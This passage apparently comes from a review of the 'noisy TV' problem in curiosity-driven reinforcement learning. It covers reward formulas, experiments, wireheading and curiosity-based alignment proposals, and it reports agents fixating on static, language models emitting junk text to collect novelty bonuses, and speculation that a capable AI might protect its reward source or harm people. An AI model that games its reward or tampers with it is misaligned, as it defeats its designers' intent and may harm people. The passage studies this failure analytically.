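In *Curiosity-Critic* (April 2026), Bhaskara and Wang start from Schmidhuber's strict standard, which tests the model on everything the agent has seen, and find a shortcut. Suppose the model's error on one picture falls from 1 to 0.6, then 0.3, and finally 0.1. The improvements of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.9, which is also the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore receive the whole sum at once, when it visits the picture:

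r = (current error) − (error that will remain after training).

The two totals are equal only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The remaining error is also unknown in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each step, the world model trains on the new observation, and the critic learns to predict the remaining error. If the critic's estimate for a noisy cell is too low, the cell stays rewarding, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data to correct the estimate.

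The formula also covers older methods. If the estimate of the remaining error is always zero, the formula gives the plain reward for prediction error. If the estimate is the error just after one training step, the formula gives a simple form of learning progress.

The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because the critic predicts one number per cell instead of 200 pixels. Its predictions came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The table compares the agents' results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The error is the world model's error on the learnable half of the grid.

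| What the agent follows | Time in learnable half, late in training | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| RND, from pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Count of visits to each cell | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Random moves | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| RND, from position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

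The agent rewarded for prediction error got stuck on the noise, as the thought experiment predicts. The share of its time spent in the learnable half fell from 11.2% early in training to about zero by step 15,000, and stayed there. Its world model ended up no better on the learnable cells than an untrained one.

One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, probably because the model is tested again on the frame it just trained on, so its error tends to fall a little even if the frame is only noise. Schmidhuber's confidence module, which learned to predict errors from many observations, might have avoided this, but Bhaskara and Wang did not test it.

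Random movement did so well because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. It would do much worse in a maze.

The noise in this grid is also unusually easy to subtract, because once the model has learned to guess 0.5 for every pixel, every frame of static produces the same error. Noise that varies in strength from frame to frame would give the critic a harder target.

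The new evidence for learning progress comes from small environments. Bhaskara and Wang ran all their experiments on one laptop and have not yet tested their method in larger environments. LPM has passed tests in Atari games, but the most direct measurements of its exploration come from a three-room maze and a car in a valley.

### Human explorers

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents LPM as an imitation of people. It cites a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues as evidence that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore, and argues that this monitoring protects them from noise.

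Modirshanechi and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in September 2025 that noise attracts people. Participants exploring an environment showed a lasting attraction to a part that was random and held no rewards. A model of novelty-seeking fitted their behavior best.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Ten and colleagues let people choose among several learning activities, so they could switch if they noticed they weren't improving at one. Participants in the 2025 experiment explored an environment where some states held rewards. They had a reason to visit unfamiliar states, which might hold rewards, even if they were learning nothing about how the random part worked. People may track their progress when choosing what to practice but follow novelty when searching for something. If so, human behavior supports LPM as a way to choose what to learn, but it doesn't show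 that people are immune to the noisy TV problem.

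## The noisy television as an example of a misspecified reward, 2013 to 2026

A reward is misspecified when the behavior that earns the most of it is not the behavior the designer wanted. In the noisy TV problem, the designer wants an agent to learn about its environment. Learning is hard to measure, so the designer rewards surprise, which usually accompanies learning. An unfamiliar corridor, for example, surprises the agent at first, and the agent learns from walking down it. But a television showing static keeps surprising the agent after it has stopped learning, so an agent that maximizes surprise will earn the most reward by finding the television and staying in front of it.

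Learning is also often a stand-in for what researchers want. In many of the maze experiments, they wanted the agent to reach a goal, and they expected surprise to lead to learning, learning to wider exploration, and exploration to the goal. Any of these links can fail. In the maze that Bastankhah and colleagues built, the RND agent thoroughly explored a coordinate that it could control but did not need.

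### How this differs from wireheading

An agent that wireheads tampers with the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the number in memory that records its reward. The agent in front of the television earns its reward without tampering. Its world model makes a prediction, and the program measures the error and computes the reward exactly as the designer specified.

The remote control makes the noisy television problem look more like wireheading. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent that causes the randomness itself "can reward itself without making any actual progress". But the remote changes only what the agent sees, not how the program calculates its reward. An agent that damaged its own world model so that everything stayed surprising would be closer to wireheading, because the model helps compute the reward.

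The noisy television and reward tampering also need different remedies. Protecting the reward code from tampering leaves the agent as attracted to the television as before. A better reward formula may remove that attraction, but an agent that can overwrite its reward doesn't need to satisfy any formula.

### Good scores from a reward for surprise

The 2018 study that put a television in a maze also contains the best evidence for rewarding surprise. Agents whose only reward was curiosity scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they used random features.

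In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complex and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. Losing all its lives would bring back the full wall, which it has seen many times, so it also tries to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that a reward for surprise often agrees with the score because game designers are good at using curiosity to guide players. But in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

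In Bowling, the curious agent beat agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI thinks the scoreboard attracted it, because the board flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. If so, the same reward would presumably have taught the agent to miss if the board had flashed after missed shots instead. In Pong, the curious agent tried to prolong the game against the computer opponent rather than win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

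This kind of agreement is good evidence that a reward will work in similar games, but weak evidence that it matches what its designer wants, because the games' makers tried to make progress interesting. Random play is also a weak baseline. A more informative test uses an environment where an agent can find surprise without making progress, as in the noisy television example.

Bowling is in one respect the more troubling example, because the agent's high score hid that it was probably pursuing something else. Anyone watching an agent sit in front of a television can see that something has gone wrong.

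### Rewarding knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter looked for a better reward formula. They studied ideal agents that start with a list of possible worlds, give each a probability, and update the probabilities after every observation.

If nothing in any of the possible worlds is random, such an agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which world it is in. Every surprise then tells it something. Once the worlds contain chance, expected surprise has two parts:

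expected surprisal = expected information gain + average entropy within each world.

Surprise combines what an agent learns with randomness it cannot predict, and a coin flip that the agent already understands adds only randomness. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter observed that agents rewarded for either of two forms of surprise are attracted to noise. They proposed an agent rewarded only for what it learns, and showed that it does not treat noise as information. Under certain conditions, it also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes.

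This solves the noisy TV problem in principle. In practice, the agent's list of possible worlds must include the true one, and the agent must calculate exact probabilities for everything on the list, which is feasible only in very small problems. The guarantee also covers only what could still happen from the agent's current situation, so it excludes learning opportunities the agent has already thrown away.

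### The alarm and the display

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, count those lost chances too. Their main example is a machine whose alarm may go off a single time, at a moment the agent can't know in advance, or may stay silent forever. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
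- If it plays, the machine reveals nothing about the alarm, but the display stays on. Whenever the agent presses a button, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a color chosen at random.

Either way, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings. It also knows from the start how the display works, so it can't learn anything from the display.

Inspection is the better way to explore. The inspecting agent's record can be used to produce a realistic record of what a playing agent would have seen, by copying the alarm readings and generating colors with coin flips. The reverse is impossible because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent, so anyone with only the playing agent's record would have to guess the inspection result. Viteri and colleagues use this as their general test. One way of acting explores better than another if, in every possible world,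 its record can be used to produce a realistic version of the other's, but not the reverse.

Several well-known rewards nevertheless favor the display:

| Reward | Best choice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based novelty bonus | Play | Total reward over any fixed period of at least 64 steps |
| Surprisal | Play | Later rewards count for less, by any discount |
| Empowerment | Play | Any discount, or the long-run average |
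| Information gain | Inspect | Any discount, or any fixed period |
| Information gain | Tie | No discount and unlimited time |

The count-based bonus is 1/√(n + 1) for a symbol the agent has already seen n times. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank symbol, so the bonuses for 10,000 observations total about 200. An agent that keeps pressing the right button on the live display spreads its observations over three symbols and receives about 340.

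Both choices yield 2 bits of surprisal at first, because each shows one of four equally likely symbols. After that, the live display yields another bit each time it shows a random color, and the blank display yields nothing.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later. The live display provides 1 bit of empowerment because the agent can choose its digit, while the agent has no influence over the alarm. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore picks the display for the control it offers, not for the noise.

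### When information gain fails

Information gain is the right reward for the alarm as long as earlier information counts for more. The agent has 2 bits to learn, one about whether the alarm will ring and, on average, one about when. Inspecting the alarm supplies the first bit immediately. If rewards are summed over unlimited time without a discount, an agent that only waits also collects 2 bits on average, so waiting and inspecting earn the same total. But the waiting agent can't rule out a later ring, however long the alarm stays silent.

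Other ways of rewarding a change in beliefs can fail even with a discount. Viteri and colleagues describe sixteen equally likely worlds that differ in four yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four facts at once. Another reveals three of them one after another and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 for each fact, or 3 in total, so the agent gets more reward for learning less. With information gain, the first action earns 4 bits and the second earns 3, so learning all four facts is rewarded more.

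Compression progress, the reward Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, can fail too. In an example with two buttons, one of the best-scoring ways to act misses available information. This result applies if the designer fixes the compressor before choosing the set of possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the compressor is given that set.

They also prove that, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, the undiscounted total of information gain increases with every real improvement in exploration. The same holds for a related reward based on squared probabilities. For infinitely many worlds, the proof needs further conditions that the alarm example does not meet. Viteri and colleagues construct another score that works for any set of worlds, but no general method can calculate it.

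These results describe the best possible policies. An agent in training might never find the policy that earns the most, so the results do not show what it would learn. They do show that better training would not cure the preference for the display, because the preference comes from the reward. They also make it doubtful that any one formula is safe everywhere, since even the safety of information gain depends on the set of worlds and on how the designer adds up the rewards.

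### Curiosity as a safety plan

In July 2023, Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that such an AI would favor humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* argues against the idea and also quotes Musk as saying he would like to pause the development of advanced AI if that were realistic.

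The noisy TV problem is one objection to this plan. *Curiosity as a solution to AGI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar proposal, and a commenter replied that the AI might start showing itself random data, depending on how curiosity is defined. An AI that can satisfy its curiosity with static does not need to keep people alive because they are interesting. The objection does not rule out curiosity as a goal, but anyone who proposes it needs to define curiosity in a way that excludes static.

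Other objections would apply even to a perfect definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to xAI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, another LessWrong post, calls the suggestion actively harmful and points out that people usually value truth because it helps them achieve something else. An AI could therefore seek information without having curiosity as its final goal.

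One commenter on *Curiosity as a solution to AGI alignment* partly defends the idea, expecting an AI that maximizes its rate of learning to preserve complex systems that it has trouble predicting, especially intelligent life. The commenter concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, because the AI might be curious about what happens when it "pokes us", or might destroy people before finding out that they are interesting.

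The noisy TV problem and the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares concern different failures. An AI stuck in front of static has a poor measure of curiosity and accomplishes little. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that succeeds at seeking truth but harms people in the process. A reward that solves the noisy TV problem would not prevent that harm, and could make it worse by making the AI a better learner.

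### What the television can't show

The noisy TV experiments support the claim that a reward can look reasonable, work in many environments, and still favor pointless behavior in others. The agents that got stuck were useless but not dangerous, since they could not build more televisions or stop someone from switching one off. A far more capable system might protect its source of reward, but showing this would require separate arguments about how such systems pursue goals.

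Popular accounts also tend to make the trap sound more certain than it was. A newspaper column reposted in Isegoria's *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity* retells a version by Janelle Shane, who writes about AI for a general audience. In it, a curious AI learns to navigate a maze until it finds a television showing random images: "As soon as the AI found the TV, it was transfixed."

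That fits OpenAI's video of an agent stuck in front of the screen, but not the measured results, in which some agents still learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues had written that, in theory, the television should be "an irresistible attraction". In its summary, OpenAI compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine, but writes more cautiously that curiosity "sometimes" traps it.

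### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added similar bonuses to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, often in mathematics, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few familiar lines of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, therefore reward a model for answers that it finds surprising itself. Their bonus B is the average surprisal of the words, or parts of words, in the answer, according to the model that wrote it. The full reward is

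r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, and ω is a weight that changes during training. The researchers set κ to 3, so before weighting, the bonus can never exceed a third of the size of r. If a wrong answer earns −1 and ω is 1, even the most surprising wrong answer still earns about −0.67.

Dai and colleagues added the cap because a model might otherwise produce surprising but poor answers, which they call reward hacking. With the bonus, a small model's average score on four sets of math problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. The gain depended on removing the bonus partway through training. When its weight stayed constant, the average was 48.2, the same as without the bonus.

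*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for rare reasoning. It estimates rarity by assigning a random list of +1s and −1s to each visit to a state and training a network to predict the average of the lists for that state. The more often a state occurs, the more the random numbers cancel and the closer the prediction gets to zero.

A filter then removes the bonus from text that is irrelevant to the problem, such as meaningless repetition, needless computer code and rare characters that the model produces only to earn the bonus. The model solved an average of 40.5% of the math problems per attempt without a bonus and 42.2% with the filtered bonus. With the unfiltered bonus it did worse than with none, solving 38.9%. The filter requires the designer to know in advance which kinds of text are irrelevant.

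Neither paper names the noisy TV problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model solving a math problem faces no outside randomness, because its choice of the next word fully determines the new state of the text. But as with the noisy TV, the reward can favor something other than progress on the task.

A model trained on math problems also has a protection that a maze explorer lacks, because a program can check every answer. *ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same but limits the bonus to 20% of the maximum base reward. Nonsense that ends in a wrong answer then earns nothing, however novel it is. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to a language model's internal states and reports that the resulting "student" model beats the original even with a very large weight on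 the novelty bonus.

When only correct answers earn the bonus, the model gets no bonus to guide its search on a problem it never solves, even though curiosity was added to help when rewards are sparse. *ExTra* uses a separate technique for these problems, in which the model starts again from part of an earlier attempt.
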